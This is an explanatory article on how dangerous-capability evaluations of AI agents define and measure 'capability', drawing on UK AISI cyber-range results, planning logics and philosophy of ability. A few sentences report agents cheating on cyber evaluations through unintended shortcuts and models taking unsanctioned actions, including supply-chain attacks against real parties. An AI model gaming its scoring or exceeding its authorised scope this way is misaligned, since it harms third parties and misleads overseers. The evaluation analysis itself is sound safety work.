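# What It Means for an AI Agent to Be Capable of a Hazardous Task

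## What does an evaluation mean when it says an agent can do something hazardous?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out a task that would do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's computer network. Developers, government institutes and independent firms run these tests before a model is released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 advanced systems in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. The public tends to hear the results as a claim that a system "can" do a task or is "capable" of it. That claim is usually based on a count of successes and failures in an artificial setting, and people who agree on the count can still disagree about whether it justifies the claim.

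### Agents, runs and scores

A language model on its own only produces text. It computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is given the text so far, a program picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Engineers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, software executes it on a computer, the output goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, standing instructions and some form of memory, and passes on the model's actions. A run is one complete, scored attempt at a task. It ends when the agent reaches the goal, stops on its own or uses up its budget, which evaluators often set in tokens.

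Most evaluations use an automatic scorer, a program that checks for something that should happen only if the agent succeeds. In capture-the-flag challenges, a common kind of security exercise, the scorer checks whether the agent has submitted the "flag", a secret string that the evaluators hid in the target system. Automatic scoring is cheap and consistent, but it checks only the outcome, so an agent that gets the string through an unintended shortcut scores the same as one that completes the task as intended. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

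The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, even with the same model and scaffold. Part of the cause is sampling, since the program that picks the next token normally draws it at random according to the model's probabilities. The environment then magnifies the difference because it responds to what the agent does. An agent that examines one machine first gets different text back than if it had started with another, and every later choice depends on that text. This may not matter much over a handful of steps, but over hundreds of commands an early mistake can use up the whole budget.

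### "The Last Ones"

AISI's test "The Last Ones" shows the effect clearly. It is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or programs practise attacks, with 4 subnets and about 20 machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the network, and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, the agent's objective is to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the evaluators group the 32 steps into 9 milestones to track progress. The original scaffold was a plain "ReAct" one, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. It included standard security tools and a mechanism that condenses the record of a run when it grows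 too long for the model to process.

In its April test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to finish it at all. It completed an average of 22 steps across the ten runs, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If the three finished runs contributed 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18, so on those seven runs alone Mythos Preview would have looked only slightly more capable than Opus 4.6.

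The figures soon changed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few runs, some of the gap may be luck, and a confidence interval would show how uncertain it is. In a long task, a slight improvement in reliability at each step can also double the share of runs an agent finishes. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of finishing would be *p*³². A finishing rate of 30% would then require *p* to be about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% would require about 98.4%. These aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry one.

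By July AISI was running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through the same range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with the older Opus 4.5. A full run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

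### What a simulated network leaves out

"The Last Ones" is a proxy task, a safe or simplified task that evaluators use in place of the hazardous one. Testing an agent by having it attack a real company would be a crime and would cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to prevent. Evaluators can also reset a simulation to the same starting state and run it again. The simulation still needs to be carefully isolated. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain.

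A proxy is less informative the more it differs from the real task, and AISI is fairly explicit about the differences here. The evaluators directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so they did not test whether it could break in. The range had no active defenders, none of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that the model was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has gained access to the network, but AISI could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

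Failure on a proxy can also mislead. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

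AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, after an infrastructure fault cut another run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

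After AI models achieved a perfect score on AISI's hardened cyber range, the argument about what they "can" do turned to the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or artificial, responded to alerts. The evaluators had switched off one protective feature of Windows because it worked badly inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems without the intermediate steps they should have needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can "reliably" compromise any hardened organisation.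 The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The two remarks are compatible because AISI was talking about how much more the models might be able to do, and Haigh about how far a result from one simulated network carries over to other networks.

### Capability and propensity

In all of these range tests, the evaluators told the agent to attack, so they were measuring capability, or what the agent is able to do. Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked or in ordinary use. To measure it, evaluators need a different kind of test, in which nobody requests the harmful act and they count how often the model commits it anyway. In September 2026, AISI reported from such a test that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

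OpenAI was more favourable in its own safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, reporting that the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may well be right, because a tendency that appears in one set of situations may not appear in another, and neither set covers everything users will ask of the model.

A model that regularly does something must be able to do it, but it may also be able to do things it hardly ever does. Refusals are a common example. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are good evidence of how hard each model is to misuse, but almost no evidence of its skill at attacking networks. AISI had the cyber safeguards disabled for Zero Energy. Otherwise,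 each refusal would have counted as a failure, and the models would have looked less able than they were. Because the safeguards were off, the scores do not describe what an ordinary customer could get out of the public versions.

### Is an agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 capable?

The April result was three successes in ten runs of "The Last Ones". Whether Mythos Preview was capable of the attack depends on what "capable" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

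If capability means already having a plan that reliably works, the seven failures count heavily against the model, because an agent with such a plan should finish nearly every time. If it means that the agent would succeed if it tried, the answer depends on what happened in the seven failed runs, particularly whether the agent was really trying. If it means a success rate, the estimate is 30%, and someone has to decide what rate is enough before the agent can be called capable or not. If it means the best performance that skilled people can get out of the model, then Mythos Preview was capable and 3 in 10 understates its capability, since its progress was still increasing with the token budget when the runs hit their limit.

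The last of these depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, more compute or further training. AISI's phrase "at least capable" fits it best, because three complete attacks are enough to show that the model can do the task, even though the other seven attempts failed. A regulator using a 50% success threshold, however, would have cleared the April version and flagged the May checkpoint of the same model from a few weeks later.

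Evaluators do not always use one meaning throughout a document. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for offensive cyber skills, reports an average success rate for one set of tasks, which rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. For another set, it reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The second measure, usually called pass@k (success in at least one of *k* runs), is much more lenient. A challenge that the agent solves in one run out of ten counts as a full success under pass@k, but as only a tenth of a success in an average.

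In its May post, AISI explained how to read one of its figures: if a cyber task resembles those in AISI's suite and takes a human expert 16 minutes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should complete it in 80% of attempts when run in AISI's testing setup with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. This wording specifies the kind of task, the success rate, the setup and the budget, while saying only that a model "can" do a task does not.

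The choice of meaning matters in practice because developers rely partly on such verdicts to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Many set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require added protection. Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the company offered the model to selected technology vendors through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more and applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Such verdicts also affect government advice. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

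Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had overreacted, because GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The benchmark comparison is fair. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about capability, since it also depends on who had access, which safeguards were running and whether anyone with a motive made a serious attempt.

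A mistaken evaluation is harder to remedy when the model is open-weight. AISI points out that once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems where they can't be monitored, and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

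## Does capability mean that the agent already has a reliable plan?

Before language models, several researchers who built software agents used the word "capability" for what an agent was equipped to do. Engineers wrote many of those agents' plans by hand, and anyone could check a claim about capability by reading the program, so it was natural to call an agent capable of a task when it already had a plan that worked.

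### Stored plans, basic actions and strategies

Some of these systems follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has beliefs about its surroundings, goals (its "desires") and a library of plans. When a stored plan suits a goal and the current beliefs, the agent commits to it, and the plan becomes an intention. Programmers typically supply the plans before the agent runs, as Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*.

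In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) write each plan as a rule φ[α]ψ, which means that α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ. They define a capability as a set of such rules for one purpose. In their example, two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. A player with the capabilities Navigate, Collect and Deposit has a winning strategy. Without Collect, the player may lose because none of its stored plans calls for picking up gold, even though that is still a legal move.

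"Capability" has a much weaker meaning in GOAL, another agent language. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues define an agent's capabilities as a set of basic actions, such as adding or deleting a belief. The agent's mental state contains beliefs and goals but no plan. A network attack consists of typed commands, so any agent with a command line already has every capability the attack needs in this sense, which is not by itself a cause for alarm.

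Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which computer scientists use to reason about systems with several agents, has a much stricter standard. A strategy in ATL is a function that assigns an action to every possible history of the system. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true when the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true in every course of events that could follow, whatever the other agents do. This guarantee depends heavily on who the other agents are. AISI's range "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, so a strategy that always worked there might fail against one person watching the alerts.

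ATL's standard is also lenient in that any strategy that exists counts, even one the agent would never find. Yadav and Sardina therefore count only the strategies that an agent's own plans can generate. This lets them compare what is physically possible for an agent with what it knows how to do.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

An agent can have a plan that often fails. Cimatti and colleagues introduced three grades of plan in 1997 and 1998, according to *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014). A weak plan reaches the goal in at least one possible course of events, and a strong plan reaches it in all of them. A strong cyclic plan may return to earlier states, but it never leads to a state from which it can't reach the goal.

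*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) illustrates these with a robot trying to pick up an object that may slip from its hand. Grabbing once is a weak plan. No strong plan exists if the object can keep slipping, but "keep grabbing until it works" is a strong cyclic plan. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) compares a strong plan to a winning strategy against an adversary and a strong cyclic plan to a winning strategy against nature. If chance decides whether the object slips, the robot's grip will eventually hold, but an adversary could make the object slip every time. Similarly, an agent can get past a software tool that crashes now and then by retrying, but a defender who changes the passwords could make every retry fail.

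Probabilities allow finer distinctions between plans. P(G | π, s) is the probability that plan π reaches goal G from starting state s, and a plan meets a threshold *p* if P(G | π, s) ≥ *p*. A weak plan has a probability above 0, and a strong plan has a probability of 1. A strong cyclic plan also has a probability of 1 if every possible outcome keeps some fixed, nonzero chance of happening, but there is no limit on how long it may take to reach the goal.

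Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish "The Last Ones" in seven runs, so it had no plan that always finishes within the token budget. It may still have had a strong cyclic plan, because the budget may have cut off runs that would eventually have finished.

### Having a plan and knowing that it works

A reliable plan is of no use to an agent that lacks the information to carry it out. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980), by Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International, is about this problem, and its main example is a locked safe. Anyone with working hands is physically able to dial the combination that opens the safe, but it would be misleading to conclude that anyone can open it. People can even know that "dial the combination of the safe" is a plan that works and still be unable to carry it out, because they do not know which movements it requires.

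Suppose a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L. Then anyone who understands safes can carry out the plan "dial 11L-22R-33L", and it will open the safe. Moore used this case against an earlier proposal by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, which he thought would count all these people as able to open the safe, even if they didn't know the combination.

An evaluator who reports that an agent "has a plan" could mean that a working plan exists, that the agent has what it needs to carry one out, or that the agent knows the plan works. In the example, a working plan exists for every safe that has a combination. A person who finds the right number on an unlabelled scrap of paper also has the plan, in the sense that they could carry it out. To know that the plan works, they must also know that the number belongs to this safe.

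Moore's definition requires the agent to know how to proceed, but not to know every step in advance. An agent can achieve a result with a single action if it knows which action the description refers to and knows that performing it will bring about the result. For a longer plan, the agent must know what to do first and know that at each later step it will know what to do next. Somebody who has written down a safe's combination but not memorised it can therefore open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling.

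*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) turns a similar idea into a formal condition. An agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ if there is a single sequence of actions that always leads to φ from every state in which ψ holds. Under this condition, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket did not know how to win, because they could not guarantee the result. Similarly, a symptom may have two possible causes, each with its own cure, and the wrong treatment may kill the patient. A doctor who can't tell the causes apart does not know how to cure the patient, because no single treatment works in both cases.

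*Strategically knowing how* (2017) uses K for "the agent knows that". The doctor satisfies K∃xφ(x), knowing that some treatment works, but not ∃xKφ(x), which requires a particular treatment that the doctor knows to work. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) extends the approach to agents that cannot tell some of their plans apart. Such an agent's ability depends on what all the plans it can't tell apart would guarantee, so one good plan among several bad ones isn't enough.

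### A lock with 1,000 combinations

The definitions are easiest to compare using the example of a lock with 1,000 possible combinations, only one of which opens it. The agent regards each combination as equally likely to be the right one.

| What the agent does | Grade of plan | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses once | Weak | 0.001 |
| Tries all 1,000 in order, with no limit on tries | Strong | 1, after 500.5 tries on average |
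| Keeps guessing at random and forgets earlier guesses | Strong cyclic | 0.632 within 1,000 tries, approaching 1 in the long run |
| Tries them in order on a lock that shuts for good after 10 wrong tries | Weak | 0.01 |

In every row, the agent knows that some combination works but not which one. If tries are unlimited, it can still plan to try every combination, and it can know that this plan is strong. If the lock permits only ten tries, the agent can't carry out that plan. With *m* different tries, the chance of success is *m*/1,000, so an agent would need 500 tries to meet a 50% threshold and 900 to meet a 90% threshold.

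Even "try them all" qualifies only under certain conditions. Wang's definition requires the whole sequence to be fixed in advance, so trying all 1,000 combinations qualifies only if the agent can dial past the right one without locking the door again. In Moore's terms, the plan is a loop, "while the lock is shut, dial the next number", and the agent must be able to tell whether the lock is shut.

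Whether an agent has a reliable plan depends on the consequences of a failed attempt, such as lost time, an alarm or a lockout. Alerts carried no penalty in the cyber range "The Last Ones". An agent that succeeds there by trying many options may have no reliable plan for a network whose owners respond to the tenth failed login.

### Agents without a plan library

A language-model agent has no plan library for an engineer to read. It has a model with billions of numerical parameters. For any history *h*, meaning all the text and tool output so far, the model together with its scaffold defines a probability distribution π(*a* | *h*) over the next action *a*. If the environment returns output *o* with probability P(*o* | *h*, *a*), the probability of a particular run is the product of these terms over its steps:

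P(run) = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) · P(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The success rate is the sum of P(run) over all runs that reach the goal. No term in the formula stands for a plan. If the agent has a plan, it is usually text the model has written into its own history, and it affects the run only by changing the probabilities of later actions.

Knowing that an agent has some plan that could work tells us almost nothing about it. Models normally give at least a tiny probability to every possible next token, unless the sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. An agent with a command line therefore has some chance of typing any sequence of commands, including one that breaks into a network. By that standard, nearly every agent has a weak plan for nearly everything its tools can do.

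It is harder to say when a learned agent "has" a plan. One option is to say that it has a plan when it is likely to act as the plan prescribes, but then having a plan becomes hard to distinguish from having a high success rate. *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) illustrates this problem. It defines a capability as an assertion that plans exist which lead from one partly described state to another, and it attaches a probability to that assertion. In its example, a manager wants to know whether a temporary delivery worker can deliver parcels but may see only how many arrive, not how the worker moves them. The manager learns the probability by counting successful deliveries, even though the definition refers to plans. In the simplest case, a manager who starts with no opinion and sees 3 deliveries in 10 attempts would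 estimate the probability as (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 33%.

Learned agents also form and repair plans during the run, but this is a weaker objection than it may seem, because Moore's definition already allows for steps that the agent works out on the way, and BDI researchers also want agents to repair their plans. Stringer and colleagues describe a planned system in which a Mars rover that finds its route blocked would search for another and patch its plan. Moore's requirement that the agent know, at each step, that it will know what to do next is more difficult. The obvious way to find out whether a language model will know what to do next is to let it continue.

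Moore also limited his account in a way that matters for learned agents. Someone can be an expert on piano technique but unable to play for lack of practice. Moore treated such skills as physical preconditions, like having working hands, rather than as knowledge. Much of what a model acquires in training is arguably closer to piano playing than to a safe combination that one could write down. This is one reason to drop the requirement that the agent have a plan and ask only whether it would succeed if it tried.

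### Grading the plan separately from the run

The plan-based definition still has an advantage over a bare count of successes, because it separates knowing what to do from being lucky. Three successes in ten runs could come from an agent that understands the network but sometimes makes mistakes, or from one that tries things until something works. The two would perform very differently on a network with lockouts. To tell them apart, evaluators can have the agent write down its plan and grade the plan separately.

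In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues did this with three models on harmless tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a model wrote a plan and then tried to carry it out in an ordinary ReAct loop. Another language model graded the plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.84 on average, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. It completed 44% without writing a plan first.

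Oota and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-V4 a scaffold that made it split each task into subgoals and gave it those subgoals one at a time. Its plans scored slightly lower, at 2.72, but its success rate rose to about 84%. Across the models and scaffolds they compared, the correlation between plan score and task success was never stronger than 0.181, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

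This was partly because agents in the ordinary loop often did not follow their plans. On three of the four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs carried out the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the benchmark. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

An agent can also succeed without finishing its plan. In the subgoal scaffold, DeepSeek-V4 solved 84% of ALFWorld tasks but completed its full plan on 37%, so it solved at least 47% of all the tasks without completing its plan.

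The correlation may be weak partly because nearly all the plans scored close to 3. When scores vary so little, a correlation computed from them tends to be low even if plan quality matters a lot. The grader may also have given high scores to plans that merely read well. Judging whether a run followed its plan is hard even for people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human annotators agreed at only 0.35, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well. The results are fairly good evidence that a high-scoring plan does not guarantee success, but much weaker evidence that plan quality makes no difference.

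Research on long tasks also finds many errors outside planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that models would still make mistakes over a long task even if their planning and knowledge were perfect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 45.1% of 6,967 classified mistakes were errors in carrying out actions, such as using the right command with the wrong options. But only 35% of these execution errors were the original mistake. The rest followed from earlier mistakes, some of which may have been in the plan.

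Evaluators have a practical reason to grade plans for hazardous tasks, since nobody has to carry them out. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how much its own model and another, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Experts scored the plans against 14 indicators. Reflection did no laboratory work to check the plans, and acknowledges that the trial does not measure hands-on skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work in practice. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the small sample and a significant outlier make that conclusion less certain.

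*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the execution that such trials leave out. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting tasks that model the production of a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The group with language models did get further through almost all of the intermediate steps. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models that are now more than a year old.

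These results concern people who carry out a model's advice by hand, and each attempt can take days. A software agent can often try several plans with little time or effort, so the quality of any one plan matters less. In the ALFWorld tests, one scaffold had the model write several plans, carry out each one and keep the most promising result. The model Qwen3.6 got its lowest plan scores in this scaffold, averaging 1.94 out of 3, but also its highest success rate, 79%.

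## Is an agent capable if it would succeed whenever it tried?

An agent without a stored plan may still be capable in the sense that it would succeed if it tried. This is the sense in which people say that a swimmer sitting on a beach can swim. Philosophers have debated this idea for more than a century. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin worked out a version for language models, starting with a naive test and repairing it step by step.

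### Why one success is not enough

In the naive test, an evaluator chooses a way to measure the ability, gives the model one question under fixed conditions and scores the answer. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if the answer is right and lacks it if the answer is wrong. Harding and Sharadin count only the architecture and parameters as the model. They call everything else "background conditions", including the prompt's wording, the method for picking tokens and the scaffold.

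They imagine a program called UNIFORM to show how little one success proves. It ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 50,000¹⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. That chance is not zero, so if "capable" meant only that success is possible, UNIFORM would be capable of passing a bar exam and of typing every command in a network attack.

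Allowing more runs does not help. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as *k* grows for any *p* > 0. In planning terms, UNIFORM has a weak plan for anything that can be done by producing text.

Harding and Sharadin therefore require reliability. The more reliably a model succeeds across a range of suitable questions, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sets a threshold to exclude "lucky guesses", counting a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success reaches some minimum δ.

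### Why a failure may prove little

People sometimes fail at things they are able to do. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may get some wrong when he is distracted or the light is poor, even though his competence has not changed. Background conditions also affect a language model's performance. It often scores higher when the prompt includes a few worked examples, even with the same parameters. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or a fault in how the scorer reads the answer.

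These two repairs lead to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, on which a model is able to do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They suggest that most people who build and test models work with this idea.

The orthodox analysis is still too permissive, as their addition examples show. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the user tells the model to answer with a random number between 50 and 60 and it happens to pick 57. An evaluator could also write a prompt template that includes the right answer to every sum. The model would get a perfect score on thousands of sums, so it would meet the orthodox standard without adding anything. Prompts that supply the ability in less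 obvious ways are harder to rule out.

Accidental success also occurs in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of logical inference. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers used to test its causal reasoning. The third requirement is therefore non-coincidence. A definition should explain why accidental successes are not evidence of ability and give evaluators a way to find them.

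### A test for trying

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a condition about trying. On their account, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across questions, its output succeeds if that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying" for convenience, without claiming that models have intentions.

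To find out whether a model is trying, an evaluator changes the input and checks the output. If the model is trying, changes relevant to the task should change the output, and irrelevant changes should not. The table applies this test to the question "What is 23 + 34?"

| Model's behaviour | First output | After 23 becomes 24 | After "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
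| Adds, but is always one too low | 56 | 57 | 56 | Yes, but fails |
| Outputs 57 on instruction | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Outputs a random number from 50 to 60 on instruction | 57 | Probably different | Probably different | No |

A model that picks at random, with equal probability, from the 11 whole numbers from 50 to 60 has a 1 in 11 chance of repeating 57 when the question is reworded. Its chance of repeating 57 after each of three separate rewordings is 1 in 1,331, so a few checks are usually enough to detect it. UNIFORM fails the test in the same way, because its output changes even when the meaning of the question doesn't.

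The full protocol has five steps:

1. Choose a way to measure the ability and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Run every question through the model and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard every output that fails it.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, in at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where it tries. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

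Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input may be relevant, so the evaluator may have almost no irrelevant changes to make. Behaviour alone may also fit more than one explanation, so they expect researchers will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings.

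### A hundred runs, most of them refusals

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 runs at a hazardous task. The agent refuses in 60, succeeds in 30, and tries but fails in 10. Its plain success rate is 30/100, or 30%. Step 4 discards the 60 refusals, so its success rate given trying is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. If every success comes from a genuine attempt, the two rates fit together as follows:

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

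Discarding the refusals is essential because, in elementary logic, "if the agent tries, it succeeds" counts as true whenever the agent does not try. On that reading, the 60 refusals would count along with the 30 successes, giving a score of 90%, and an agent that refused every time would score 100%.

The formula also helps explain how different methods affect a model. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks but mostly leaves unchanged its chance of succeeding if it tries. Prompting a model to reason step by step can raise that chance without affecting whether the model tries. Worked examples in a prompt may help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another one.

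In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. If we assume, for illustration, that both models tried whenever they did not refuse and succeeded in 75% of their attempts, their success rates across all requests would be about 6% and 31%, even though they were equally able. Someone choosing a model for public release would care about these overall rates, while someone worried about a stolen copy with its safeguards removed would care more about the 75%.

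*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) provides some evidence for keeping the two factors separate. It finds that propensities and capabilities together predict a model's performance better than capabilities alone. For example, a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Propensity here covers more than whether a model tries, so the result supports the general distinction more than the exact formula.

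A success rate given trying can be misleading when there are few attempts. If the agent refuses in 98 runs and succeeds in the other two, its success rate given trying is 100%. But an agent that succeeds in only half of its attempts would also succeed in both of two attempts a quarter of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 100% for two successes in two attempts, and about 59% to 87% for 30 successes in 40 attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about ability when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

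More attempts do not remove the problem if the agent chooses which tasks to try. Suppose 50 of the 100 runs involve easy targets and 50 involve hard ones. The agent tries 35 of the easy runs and succeeds in 29, and it tries 5 of the hard runs and succeeds in 1. As before, that makes 30 successes in 40 attempts, or 75%. But if it had tried in every run, with the same success rate for each kind of target, it would have succeeded in only about 51%. The 75% covers only the runs in which the agent chose to try, while the claim that it would succeed if it tried also covers the runs in which it refused.

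This is the difference between observing a condition and bringing it about. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which tests models that handle images as well as text, makes the same distinction for the prerequisites of a task. It defines capability on a task X as

Cap(X; *a*) = P(X = 1 | do(A = *a*))

where "do" means that the researchers set the state A of the prerequisites themselves. By supplying the correct answers to earlier steps, they can measure performance on a later step without simply selecting the cases in which the model got the earlier steps right. To do the same for trying, evaluators would have to make the agent try in all 100 runs, for example by removing its safeguards, and then count its successes.

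Evaluators should also decide what counts as trying before anyone sees the scores. Reclassifying 5 of the 10 failed attempts as non-attempts would raise the success rate from 75% (30/40) to about 86% (30/35). Reclassifying all 10 would raise it to 100%.

### What philosophers found wrong with the simple version

According to the simplest form of the conditional analysis, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. David Hume proposed an early version of this idea in 1748, and the philosopher G. E. Moore developed it in the early twentieth century.

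J. L. Austin raised a well-known difficulty for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses. It is then false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but presumably she was able to make it.

One reply distinguishes two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the generic (or general) ability to serve. With a racket and ball at the service line, she also has the specific ability to serve there and then. Similarly, the golfer had a generic ability to make short putts but lacked the specific ability to make that one. Harding and Sharadin's definition concerns generic ability and requires reliable success, so it can allow a few missed putts.

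In Romy Jaster's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The 75% in the example estimates this proportion if the runs are a fair sample of those situations. What counts as "sufficiently high" is still undecided.

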